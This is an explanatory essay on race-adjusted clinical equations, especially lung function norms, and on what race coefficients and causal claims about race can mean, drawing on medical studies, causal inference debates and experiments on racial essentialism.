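These results are good evidence that one norm for all Black Americans is crude, but much weaker evidence that genes cause the Black–White gap. UCSF, which co-led the research, acknowledged in its announcement, *Genetic ancestry data improve diagnosis in asthma and lung disease* (2010), that social and environmental exposures could influence the association between ancestry and lung function. Kumar and colleagues used each person's overall percentage of African ancestry, which is less effective at separating genes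 from living conditions than the kidney researchers' analysis of a single stretch of DNA.

The size of the association is also a reason for caution. Black Americans average about 83% African ancestry, so at 11.8 ml per percentage point their FVC should be almost a litre below that of White Americans. Gaffney, McCormick and colleagues (2021) found an actual difference of 0.6 litres in the national survey they analysed in *Prognostic implications of differences in forced vital capacity*. Either the estimate is too high for the general population, or FVC can't be extrapolated from ancestry so simply.

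Some clinicians still think that the race-averaged norm discards useful information. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the history of lung equations is racist but asks whether doctors are ready to ignore physiological variation related to ancestry. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to measure ancestry or body proportions than to use self-reported race.

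### Do deaths and symptoms show which norm is right?

Doctors can't check a norm directly because it estimates how well a sick person's lungs would work if that person were healthy. Researchers can compare the predictions with healthy volunteers' results, but a race-averaged norm will, by design, be too high for some groups and too low for others. They have therefore tested whether scores predict death, symptoms and disease.

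In 2012 Peter Burney and Richard Hooper found that Black and White Americans of the same age, sex, height and FVC in litres had similar mortality. Their data came from only four communities, so Gaffney and colleagues repeated the test with 9,037 adults from a national survey, followed for 21 to 27 years. At the same age and sex, Black participants died at 1.46 times the rate of White participants. Adjusting for height and FVC in litres reduced the ratio to 1.03. When the researchers adjusted instead for each person's score on the separate norm for their race, the ratio was 1.52.

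They concluded that separate norms hide a loss of lung function linked to earlier death. The choice of norm changes who looks ill. Under the White norm, 39.9% of Black participants had an abnormally low FVC, compared with 8.8% of White participants. Under the separate norm, the share of Black participants fell to 4.8%.

However, part of the mortality result is arithmetic. People with smaller lung volumes died sooner, and Black participants had smaller volumes on average, so adjusting for litres was bound to reduce the racial difference in deaths. It would have done so even if Black Americans had harmlessly smaller lungs from birth and died earlier only because of worse medical care. Separate norms remove the average difference in volume from the score, so the difference in deaths stays in the model's estimate for race. Chronic lung disease was the recorded cause of only 3.1% of Black deaths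 and 6.0% of White deaths, so lung volume must have been largely a sign of general health.

The result is still useful to a doctor who reads the score as a warning. Two patients with the same volume face about the same risk, so a scoring system that calls only one of them healthy is misleading about that risk. The link between volume and survival also holds outside the United States. *A cohort study of forced vital capacity, airway obstruction, and survival* followed 9,927 people at 16 sites in several countries and found lower mortality among those with a higher FVC, with little sign of real regional differences. Because the study compared people within each site, though, it doesn't show that the same volume means the same risk in different countries.

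Damage inside the lungs is more direct evidence than death from any cause. HealthDay's *Emphysema Prevalence Higher in Black Adults* describes a study that looked for emphysema, the destruction of the lungs' air sacs, in people with normal scores. A normal score was less reassuring for Black men than for White men. Among men whose FEV1 was 80–99% of the volume predicted by the separate norms, 15.5% of Black men and 4.0% of White men had emphysema.

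The norm explains only some of that difference. Among Black men who scored 100–120%, 14.6% had emphysema. The same men would score roughly 86–103% on a White norm, which is about a sixth higher in the earlier example. Only 4.0% of White men who scored in a similar range had emphysema. Changing the norm would have flagged some of the affected Black men, but spirometry would still have missed many others.

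### Why a crude norm predicts death better

James Diao and colleagues made the largest comparison of the 2012 and 2022 equations, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. They used data on 369,077 people from four research cohorts and the US transplant list. They measured accuracy with the C statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a given outcome has a worse score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Across 11 outcomes, including breathlessness, new asthma and death, the two equations' C statistics never differed by more than about 0.01.

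This similarity is weak evidence about which norm is right, because the C statistic could barely have changed either way. Changing a racial norm hardly affects the order of two people of the same race. About 95% of the British participants who supplied the data on new asthma and chronic lung disease were White, so both people were White in roughly nine out of ten random pairs.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi exposed a deeper problem by testing a norm that nobody would use. It predicts the same FEV1 for a tall man of 25 and a short woman of 80, and for everyone else. They applied it to people in US health surveys who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or disease. The table shows the C statistics.

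| Outcome | Separate norms | Race-averaged norm | Same norm for everyone, of any age, sex or height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Cough for more than three months | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.560 |

The crude norm predicted death much better than either real norm because it doesn't adjust for age. Lung volume falls with age, and old people die sooner. An 80-year-old woman with healthy lungs might have an FEV1 of 1.8 litres, and a 25-year-old man with bad asthma might have one of 3.2 litres. Her score is worse under the crude norm. She will probably die first, but he is the one who needs treatment for his lungs.

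A norm can therefore predict death better if its scores still reflect anything related to death, including race. Black Americans die younger on average, so a norm that gives them lower scores could predict death slightly better even if their smaller lungs were harmless. Gaffney and colleagues adjusted for age, so age can't explain their result, but race could still affect it. Tests that compare scores with breathlessness or lung scans are less vulnerable to this problem, and they mostly show that separate norms don't help. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better than race-free ones at explaining breathlessness or scan results.

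### Who gains and who loses

The norms are about equally accurate on average, but a small shift near a cut-off reclassifies many people, as with the kidney equations. Diao and colleagues projected the effects of switching the whole United States from the 2012 equations to GLI Global.

| Result | Change for Black Americans | Change for White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
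| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |

These are projections from survey data and include people who would never seek the job or the payment. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to AHCJ's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. There is little doubt about the direction of the changes. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the switch raised the rated severity of lung impairment for 22.8% of Black people and lowered it for 0.3%. Among White people, it lowered the rated severity for 19.3% and raised it for 0.2%.

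Nobody knows how many of the new diagnoses are correct. Diao and colleagues found that, with the usual cut-off for normal, the race-averaged norm flagged more of the Black participants who had respiratory problems, but also more of those who didn't. Among White and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both.

### One score for treatment and for work

If a shared norm replaces the separate ones, the equation no longer uses race, but average scores differ by race. In the earlier example, a Black man with his group's average volume of 3.85 litres and a White man with his group's average of 4.49 litres both score 100% on their separate norms. With a shared norm of 4.24 litres, the Black man scores 91% and the White man 106%.

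Fairness researchers say a score satisfies independence if it has no relation to race, and sufficiency if the same score means the same risk for every race. Separate norms roughly achieve independence, and the mortality studies suggest that raw volumes and shared norms come closer to sufficiency. No score can achieve both while one group has a higher risk of death, because if the groups had the same spread of scores and each score meant the same risk, their overall risks would be equal.

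Sufficiency is usually the better aim for treatment, because a doctor wants a score of 75% to mean the same danger in every patient and needs to find damage whether pollution or something else caused it. For disability claims, too, a separate norm can deny compensation to a worker whose lungs have been harmed. According to Mass General Brigham, a 2025 article by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues called for a remedy for people whose impairment may have been underestimated by race-based equations.

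A shared norm affects job applicants differently, because a Black applicant is more likely to fail than a White applicant who is equally healthy for his own group. If exposure caused the difference, the Black applicant has already been harmed and now loses the job because of that harm. The cotton-dust rule was meant to prevent this problem. An employer could reply that a firefighter needs enough lung function to do the work, whatever caused a shortfall. That is a good reason to test whether applicants can do the work, but a percentage of a predicted norm is a poor test of this, because a short man can pass with fewer litres than a tall man who fails.

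The division between medicine and work has exceptions. Diao and colleagues cite research in which surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer operations for Black patients when they interpreted lung-function results with race-free equations. This could spare some patients surgery their lungs can't withstand, but deny others their best chance of a cure.

Bhakta and colleagues recommend re-examining any fixed threshold that lacks evidence of benefit and relying more on measurements that depend less on a racial norm. One is the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which doctors use to detect blocked airways and which varies very little by race. Another is the change in a patient's own results over time. If a mill worker's FEV1 falls from 3.9 to 3.5 litres in five years, the 0.4-litre loss is more than ageing usually causes, and it is the same whichever norm is used. However, a first test has no earlier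 result to compare with, and many people take one only when they apply for a job or already feel ill.

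## Can race be a cause, and what does its coefficient mean?

The arguments over the kidney and lung equations were largely about what caused a difference between groups. A race coefficient can't identify the cause by itself, because race can predict an outcome without having its own effect on it, as in the earlier example of damp homes.

Suppose a disease strikes 20% of people who breathe a certain pollutant and 5% of those who don't, whatever their group. In one city, 60% of group A and 20% of group B breathe it. The risk is then 14% in A (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5) and 8% in B (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). A model that knows only a person's group fits these figures with

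risk = 8 + 6 × (group A)

If the developer adds exposure to the pollutant, the best fit becomes

risk = 5 + 15 × (exposed) + 0 × (group A)

The race coefficient has dropped from 6 points to zero. Both models predict risk correctly in this city, but only the second works elsewhere. In a city where 40% of each group breathe the pollutant, the true risk is 11% for both (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5), but the first model still predicts 14% and 8%. If the groups are the same size, these errors cancel out, so a developer who compared only the total number of predicted and actual cases would miss them.

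The first model could still be useful in the city where it was built. A clinic that could screen only 100 people, and had no information about exposure, would expect to find 14 cases if it screened people in A and 8 if it screened people in B. But the model doesn't show how to prevent the disease, because the city would have to remove a pollutant that the model doesn't include.

With real data, the race coefficient would rarely fall to exactly zero. Suppose the exposure records are wrong for a random 20% of people. Because exposure is more common in A, 86% of the members recorded as exposed really are, compared with 50% in B. The risk is therefore 17.9% in A and 12.5% in B among people recorded as exposed, and 9.1% and 5.9% among those recorded as unexposed. With groups of equal size, the race coefficient would be about 4 percentage points, two thirds of the original gap, even though people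 with the same true exposure have the same risk in both groups. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* warns that this kind of error can inflate the race effect in studies that adjust for income, education and similar measures.

A coefficient of zero can also mislead. If landlords in the first city refused to rent to members of A outside the polluted districts, then racial discrimination caused the extra cases, and adjusting for exposure hides this. The same article cites the epidemiologists Jay Kaufman and Richard Cooper, who argue that a person's race is fixed before their social and bodily circumstances and that, in a racially stratified society, those circumstances follow from it. Adjusting for those circumstances can therefore remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

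### The manipulation objection

Statisticians often define a cause by comparing two possible outcomes for the same person. The effect of a drug on a patient's blood pressure is

effect = *Y*(drug) − *Y*(no drug)

where *Y* is her blood pressure in each case. Nobody can observe both, so researchers give the drug to a random half of a group and compare averages.

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that, in this sense, a cause must be something that an experiment could in principle impose or withhold. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) quotes the passage where he applied this to attributes. Holland wrote that for an attribute to change, the person has to change in some way and is then no longer the same unit, so statements that treat an attribute as a cause are only statements of association. By this standard, the first model's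 6 points describe a difference between two sets of people, not an effect on anyone.

Other researchers think this confuses what exists with what people can do. Mossé and colleagues mention the comparison with smoking. Researchers can't force people to smoke, but they infer the effects of smoking by comparing otherwise similar smokers and non-smokers, even though a given smoker might have been a very different person without the habit.

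The comparison answers only part of the objection, because it is fairly clear what it means not to smoke but much less clear what it would mean for a Black man in Memphis to have been white. He might have lived the same life until his skin became paler yesterday, or he might have been born to white parents and grown up at a different address. His risk of asthma could be much the same in the first case but very different in the second. Holland's objection is therefore most useful as a reason for researchers to specify exactly which change they mean.

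The epidemiologists VanderWeele and Robinson explain in *Rejoinder* (2014) that they wanted to interpret race coefficients causally without imagining an intervention on race itself. They imagine changing other variables instead. On their approach, the race coefficient that remains after adjusting for those variables can be read as the gap that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of them.

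Suppose clinics in the first city also treat members of A later, which adds 2 points to their risk at any level of exposure. A's risk is now 16% (0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 7) and B's is still 8%. In a model that includes exposure, the race coefficient is 2. If the city cut A's exposure to B's level of 20%, A's risk would fall to 10% (0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 7), leaving a gap of 2 points. So the coefficient correctly predicts the gap that would remain after cleaning the air, though it doesn't show that late treatment is the cause. The prediction is reliable only if the model estimates the pollutant's own effect correctly. If people who breathe the pollutant also smoke more, and the model leaves out smoking, the prediction will be wrong.

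VanderWeele and Robinson add that the meaning of the coefficient depends on whether researchers adjust for social and economic conditions early or later in life. Researchers who adjust for parents' income estimate the gap that would remain if children of both groups had started out equally well off. If they adjust for a person's own income at 50, they also remove the effects of any discrimination that held back that person's career.

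Holland's problem doesn't arise inside an algorithm, because anyone can change the race input and rerun the formula. Doing this with the 2009 kidney equation moved the 55-year-old man's estimate from 18.5 to 21.5. The race input therefore has a causal effect on the estimate. It doesn't follow that race has a causal effect on the kidney, and the coefficient alone is no evidence that it does.

### Signals and separate elements

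In studies of discrimination, researchers can often manipulate what a decision-maker believes about someone's race. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) recommended studying perceived race instead of race itself. This also makes the timing clearer, because an employer forms an impression of an applicant's race when reading the CV. The applicant's schooling came earlier, so it counts as background, even if discrimination limited it.

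In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. Mossé and colleagues report that CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than the others, and that a better CV helped applicants with white-sounding names more. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the applicants can't explain the result.

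It is less certain that the employers were reacting only to race. A name such as Lakisha Washington may also suggest a poorer family than Emily Walsh does, so strictly the experiment measured the effect of the name and everything employers associated with it. That is still good evidence of unfair treatment, since an employer who rejects Lakisha on the assumption that she is poor has made that assumption because of her name.

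In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, the political scientists Sen and Wasow (2016) propose dividing race into elements such as skin colour, neighbourhood, language and social class. They describe two research designs that could then support causal claims. Researchers can expose people to a cue of race, as the CV experiment did, or compare members of the same group who differ in one changeable element. For example, if a housing lottery moved some members of group A out of the polluted districts, comparing winners with losers would show the effect of neighbourhood within that group.

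Only the second design helps much with a medical equation. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions experiments that randomly assign a race to invented patients and record what clinicians decide. A doctor may react to the name on a file, but changing the name on a blood sample doesn't change the creatinine in it. Other people's perceptions of race can affect the body only indirectly, for example through years of stress or worse medical care, and experimenters can't assign those at random.

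### If neighbourhood is part of race

Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea of two people who are identical except for race. She accepts that experiments with names get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, as do disguises like the white make-up the comedian Eddie Murphy wore in a 1984 television sketch to find out how New Yorkers treated him as a white man. But if slavery, segregated housing and unequal policing made the racial categories what they are, then skin colour and names are only signs of race. In her view, an experiment that changes these signs and keeps everything else equal mistakes the signs for the category.

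*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) extends this argument to perceptions. It imagines a society that believes in witches and officially identifies them by whether they weigh less than a duck. An anthropologist there shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one. Onlookers who see the pointed hat conclude that she is light, but they also see a witch casting a spell with a wand. The others see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch, so changing the hat changes the meaning of the stick, even though the anthropologist kept the stick the same.

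There is some evidence that race changes the meaning of behaviour in this way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite a study in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes, so signs of status also affect how people perceive race.

Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone. Suppose researchers show prosecutors a Black and a white arrestee with identical files, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Prosecutors may expect to find the Black arrestee there but be surprised by the white one, in which case matching the files on location has made them differ in how unusual that location seems.

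This affects how researchers interpret a finding of no difference. In 2022 Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their records were similar, and concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging there. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this shows fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat similar records alike. If police make an arrest for one offence in five in Brownsville and one in twenty in a rich white district, two earlier arrests suggest about 10 offences by a Brownsville resident and 40 by a resident of the rich district. A prosecutor who treats both records the same is arguably harsher on the Brownsville resident.

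They conclude that researchers can't use statistics alone to decide what to hold equal, and have to defend a view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. That seems right. Kohler-Hausmann earlier went much further, denying that discrimination can be defined as the effect of race at all. But whether a prosecutor would treat the same file differently if it had another name on it is a clear question with an answer. Defendants have good reason to care about it, even if it isn't the only question about fairness.

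### Switching race in a fairness test

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) apply the objection to counterfactual fairness, a standard for algorithms that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under this standard, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. The usual example is a model that predicts law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades and entrance test scores. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that the standard assumes everything else about the student stays the same when race changes, which makes little sense if race is a social position.

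The definition itself is less restrictive than that, because it holds fixed only the background factors outside the causal model. If the model includes an arrow from race to grades, changing the student's race also changes the grades. Suppose that, in the model, unequal schooling lowers the average Black student's test score by 5 points. A Black student with a score of 150 then corresponds to a white student with 155, and the definition requires that the two get the same prediction.

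Kasirzadeh and Smart's deeper worry still applies after this correction, because somebody has to decide which arrows to draw and how strong the effects are. If there is no arrow from race to the test score, the student's white counterpart would score 150, and a model could pass under one assumption and fail under the other. The data are consistent with both assumptions, since a 5-point gap between groups could come from race's effects on schooling or from something the developer considers separate from race.

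In discussing employment discrimination, the computer scientist Judea Pearl has asked what the employer would have done if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same". *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023) describes a similar criticism of this formulation, that it treats race as nothing more than skin colour.

### Must everything else be equal?

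Sen and Wasow and their constructionist critics all assume that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. In *Which Effect of Race?* (July 2026), Leavitt argued that causal inference allows this but doesn't require it. In Leavitt's version of the prosecutor example, a researcher can compare a Black and a white arrestee who were both in Brownsville, or a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white arrestee on the Upper East Side, a rich and mostly white part of Manhattan. Each comparison concerns how the same prosecutor would respond to two different files, so each measures a causal effect.

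Let *y*(*r*, *v*) be the share of files that prosecutors would charge if the file showed race *r* and other features *v*. The two extreme definitions are:

all-else-equal effect = Σ *w*(*v*) × [*y*(Black, *v*) − *y*(white, *v*)]

within-race effect = Σ *b*(*v*) × *y*(Black, *v*) − Σ *a*(*v*) × *y*(white, *v*)

The sums run over all possible features. The first definition uses one set of weights, *w*, for both races. The second weights Black files by how common each feature is among Black arrestees (*b*), and white files by how common it is among white arrestees (*a*).

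Suppose prosecutors would charge 70% of people arrested in Brownsville and 50% of those arrested on the Upper East Side, regardless of race. Suppose also that 80% of the Black people arrested in these two neighborhoods are arrested in Brownsville, compared with 20% of the white people. The all-else-equal effect of race is zero. But prosecutors would charge 66% of the Black people and 54% of the white people overall, so the within-race effect is 12 percentage points.

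Researchers can also hold some features equal across racial groups and let others differ. The Institute of Medicine's 2002 definition of a racial disparity excludes differences in care that result from patients' clinical needs or preferences. Researchers who follow it compare patients with the same health status but don't adjust for income, because having less money doesn't justify worse treatment.

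Leavitt thinks researchers have overlooked this choice because they use the word "confounding" for two things. An experiment goes wrong if harsher prosecutors are more likely to receive the Black files, because researchers then can't separate the file's effect from the prosecutor's. Randomly assigning files to prosecutors prevents this, even if Black and white files don't mention Brownsville equally often. As long as every combination of race and features goes to some prosecutors, researchers can calculate either effect from the same data by changing the weights. Few studies explain the weights they use. In a review of experiments that vary several features at once, 88% gave every option the same probability, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

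Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing an experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a recorded speech by an invented politician, introduced as Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, willingness to vote for him and whether they felt represented.

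Leavitt based the weights on the accents of real US House candidates who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| Candidate | Rating with American accent | Rating with native accent | Real candidates with native accent | Rating weighted by real accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% | 0.50 |
| Latino | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% | 0.60 |

With the accent held equal, voters showed no preference for the Latino candidate (estimated effect −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). With accents weighted as they occur among real candidates, the effect was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15).

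The table also shows that the 0.10 comes from listeners' preference for a native accent, which they rewarded just as much in the White candidate. This counts as a preference for a candidate of one's own ethnicity only if speaking Spanish like a native is part of what being Hispanic means. Leavitt presents that as a view researchers may adopt, and many scholars of Latino politics hold it. But a party choosing a candidate would learn more from the table than from either summary, because it shows that a White politician with a native accent would do equally well.

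The finding of no preference also applies only to the speeches that included Spanish. When the speech was in English, listeners who thought the candidate was Hispanic because of his name and label rated him 0.14 higher. When the candidate labeled White spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of listeners thought he was Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. Listeners had partly judged his ethnicity from the accent, which supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people perceive race and other features together.

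In the pollutant example, similar calculations give an all-else-equal difference of zero and a within-group difference of 6 points. Leavitt's argument doesn't justify calling the 6 points an effect of race, because it requires decision-makers who could respond to either of two files and who are randomly assigned one of them. A disease has no decision-maker, and nobody assigned the residents to polluted and clean districts at random.

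### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues argue that race itself can be a cause, not just people's perceptions of it or its separate elements. They compare race with colour. Suppose a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson card. The bird pecked because the card was crimson, and also because it was red. These explanations are compatible because being crimson is one way of being red.

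A standard causal model can't include a card's being red and its being crimson as separate causes. Such models require modularity, meaning that it must be possible to change each variable without directly changing the others, and nobody can turn a red card blue and leave it crimson. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu argue that race has the same problem. If a name like Jamal is part of the social meaning of being Black, a model can't treat the name and the race as separate variables.

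The proposed solution uses two models, a detailed one that includes a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education, neighbourhood and so on, and a simpler one that contains only race and the outcome. A rule, which Mossé and colleagues call an alignment, specifies which combinations of details count as which race. The simpler model is a legitimate abstraction if it is causally consistent, meaning that every way of changing race in the detailed model has the same effect on the outcome. In the bird example, changing crimson to turquoise and changing scarlet to cyan both stop the pecking, so "red" meets this condition.

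This removes the logical obstacle to calling race a cause, and it makes researchers state what they think race consists of. But race will often fail the consistency test. If accent is part of ethnicity, there are several ways to change the politician in Zárate's experiment from White to Latino. Changing his name and label while he keeps a native accent changes his rating by −0.01. Changing his accent from American to native as well raises it by 0.13. These two versions of the same change in ethnicity have clearly different effects. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which nearly all versions have an effect close to the average, but these two effects are too far apart for that to help much.

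Consistency is even less likely to hold for medical outcomes. The details that lead the rule to classify someone as "Black" could include both ancestry and address, and there is no reason to expect that changing one would affect the lungs as much as changing the other. When consistency fails, "race caused it" is too vague to be useful, just as "the card's colour caused it" would be if the bird pecked only at crimson cards. A more useful claim would name the detail that made the difference.

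### Interpreting an algorithm's race coefficient

A race coefficient in a prediction model is the average difference in the outcome between people who reported different races but have the same values for the model's other inputs. It describes the place and period the data came from. Researchers can check this description without deciding whether race is a cause. The description implies that the coefficient will change when the developer adds an input, measures one better or moves to another population, as the kidney factor did in all three cases.

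It also explains why arguing for a biological cause by elimination doesn't work. Researchers sometimes adjust for income and education, find that a racial difference remains, and attribute the rest to inherited differences. In the first city, that reasoning would attribute 4 points to group A's biology when they came from badly recorded pollution. The remaining difference includes the effects of everything the model left out or measured poorly, such as how doctors treat the patients.

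Calling a race coefficient "biological" is ambiguous, since living conditions also change people's bodies. Someone who means that the coefficient reflects an inherited difference needs direct evidence. They would have to identify a bodily process that affects the outcome and the genetic variants that influence that process, and show that those variants differ in frequency between the groups. They would also have to show that the variants affect the outcome among people who live in similar conditions, for example by comparing siblings. The variants' effects would have to add up to roughly the size of the coefficient.

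The *GATM* variants in the kidney research come closest to meeting these requirements, but they seem to explain less than half of the difference in creatinine between Black patients and others. The genetic evidence for the lung equations is much weaker because it separates genes from living conditions less clearly.

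## Does using race as a predictor spread the belief that race is biological?

People may take a race coefficient for a fact of nature, although it doesn't show what caused a difference between racial groups. Critics call this mistake reification, which means treating a category that people made as a natural thing with its own causal powers. It often goes with racial essentialism, the belief that members of a race share an inner nature that explains their traits. In 2020 the American Medical Association called for eliminating racial essentialism from US health care, according to the National Academies' *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity* (2023).

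The charge that algorithms reify race combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Developers may mistake a correlation with race for an inborn difference. Doctors and patients may come to believe in inborn differences because clinical tools calculate results differently by race. Decisions based on race may widen the gaps between groups, so that later data seem to confirm the original assumption.

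### Mistaking a correlation for nature

The sociologist Troy Duster made an influential case against researchers' use of race in 2005. His main example was BiDil, a combination of two heart drugs that had failed in the general population but worked in a trial of 1,050 patients, all identified as African American. Since the trial included nobody else, it couldn't show that race affected how well the drug worked. US regulators approved BiDil in 2005 for Black patients only. Steimle and Schües (2025) say in *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* that this decision reignited the debate about genetic differences between races.

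The company had pointed out that African Americans aged 45 to 64 were 2.5 times as likely as white people to die of heart failure. Duster replied that this age group accounted for only about 6% of deaths from heart failure, and that the racial difference nearly disappeared after 65. He wanted regulators to approve BiDil only if research continued into which genetic markers affected the response, so that anyone with those markers could have the drug.

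Duster also argued that racial categories can shape a study before anyone analyses the data. Geneticists often sampled people from a few distant regions because stored samples from those groups were easy to get. Some alleles will differ in frequency between any two groups, even randomly chosen ones, so a study that samples three "races" is bound to find differences between them.

*Racialized algorithms for kidney function* similarly criticizes the kidney equation, arguing that its racial correction hides the damage that social neglect does to health. Researchers proposed a racial difference in 1999 and cited muscle mass to explain it. They may have been too quick to give a physical explanation, but muscle does seem to account for part of the difference in creatinine.

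Researchers adjust polygenic scores for genetic ancestry when they develop them, but Kaplan and Fullerton point out that the resulting risk estimates are usually for patients grouped by self-identified race. This mistakenly treats ancestry and race as the same measure. Kaplan and Fullerton also worry that too much attention to genes distracts policymakers from poverty and racism.

### The dilemma of using or ignoring race

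Benthall and Haynes extend the charge to software in general. They describe a cycle in which people assign each other to races, and housing, schools and jobs then separate them. The separated groups get unequal opportunities, and their unequal outcomes make the categories look natural. A developer who ignores race will build a system that reproduces the inequality in its data, but using racial statistics, even to make the system fairer, treats the categories as facts about people and helps to preserve them.

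The evidence for these two harms is unequal. COMPAS didn't use race as an input, but its error rates still differed by race. Benthall and Haynes argue for the other harm with a history of US law, which shows that official categories entrench inequality when governments use them to deny people citizenship or rights. It doesn't follow that a fairness audit has the same effect, and they don't report testing whether it does.

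Their way out is to look for segregation without using racial labels. The standard measure of segregation needs such labels:

D = ½ Σ |*w*/*W* − *b*/*B*|

Here *w* and *b* are the numbers of white and Black people in a district, *W* and *B* are the city's totals, and the sum runs over all districts. If 80% of white residents and 20% of Black residents live in one of a city's two districts, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. Benthall and Haynes would instead collect facts about each person's appearance, social class and national origin, total them by district, and use principal component analysis to find the combination that differs most between districts.

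Suppose 80% of people in the north of a city have dark skin, 60% are poor and 30% have a foreign-born parent. In the south, the figures are 20%, 20% and 30%. The districts differ by 60 percentage points in skin colour, 40 in poverty and none in parents' birthplace. A simplified version of the method would give each person 0.6 for dark skin and 0.4 for poverty, and put everyone who scores above 0.5 in one group. That group would include everyone with dark skin and no one else. If the poverty gap were the larger one, the group would instead be made up of the poor, whatever their skin colour.

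Benthall and Haynes would welcome the second result, because it could reveal unrecognized discrimination. But they also suggest checking the groups against racial labels, which brings back the categories they wanted to avoid. The method requires a developer to collect people's skin colour, perhaps from photographs, which many would find more intrusive than ticking a box on a form. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system when they proposed it.

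### What people learn from news and lessons

Experiments show that some information about race and disease strengthens essentialist beliefs. In 2013 Phelan, Link and Feldman published a test of Duster's worry that reports of genetic differences in disease would make people believe in much broader racial differences. In their survey of 559 American adults, people who read a news story about a racial difference in genetic risk for heart attacks believed more strongly in essential racial differences than people who read no story or one that presented race as a social construct. A story presenting race as a genetic reality had almost the same effect.

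The researchers also found that news articles about racial differences in the genetics of disease became more common between 1985 and 2008. These were less likely than other articles on race and genetics to discuss the social implications.

School lessons can have a similar effect. *Humane genomics education can reduce racism* (Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier randomized trials in which pupils learned how common sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis are in Black and white populations. The pupils came to think, wrongly, that most people of one race carry certain variants and nobody of another race does. This made them more likely to believe that genes cause racial gaps in areas such as education.

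Donovan and colleagues then tested whether better lessons could weaken such beliefs. They recruited 15 teachers and 1,063 pupils in six US states, and gave the teachers 40 hours of training. Each class spent three weeks on basic genetics and three weeks on human genetic variation and the joint influence of genes and environment, in random order. After the first three weeks, classes that had studied variation scored 0.24 points lower on essentialism than the others. They were also more likely to regard race as a social construct, although the lessons didn't mention the idea. The results were similar when the classes swapped.

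The effect was modest. Donovan and colleagues estimate that one pupil in 14 changed their belief, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 8 to one in 131. A second experiment, which gave 1,001 undergraduates hour-long online lessons, suggested that learning how genetic variation is distributed mattered most. On average, Americans think 37% of this variation lies between races, but the actual share is about 5%.

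Like the sickle cell lesson, a race-adjusted equation gives a medical difference between races without showing how much individuals overlap. But unlike the lesson and the heart attack story, it doesn't mention genes. Those experiments therefore make it plausible that such equations encourage essentialism, but they don't show it.

### Do race-adjusted equations change what doctors believe?

No published study seems to have tested whether using a race-adjusted algorithm changes anyone's beliefs about race. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign medical students to use either the 2009 or the 2021 kidney equation on the same cases, then measure their beliefs about race.

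Good evidence shows that false beliefs about race are common in medicine. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) describes a survey of 222 white American medical students and residents by Hoffman and colleagues (2016). Among first- and second-year students, 40% believed that Black people have thicker skin. Trainees who held more false beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations. But students that early in their training have had little practice with clinical equations, so they probably got the idea elsewhere.

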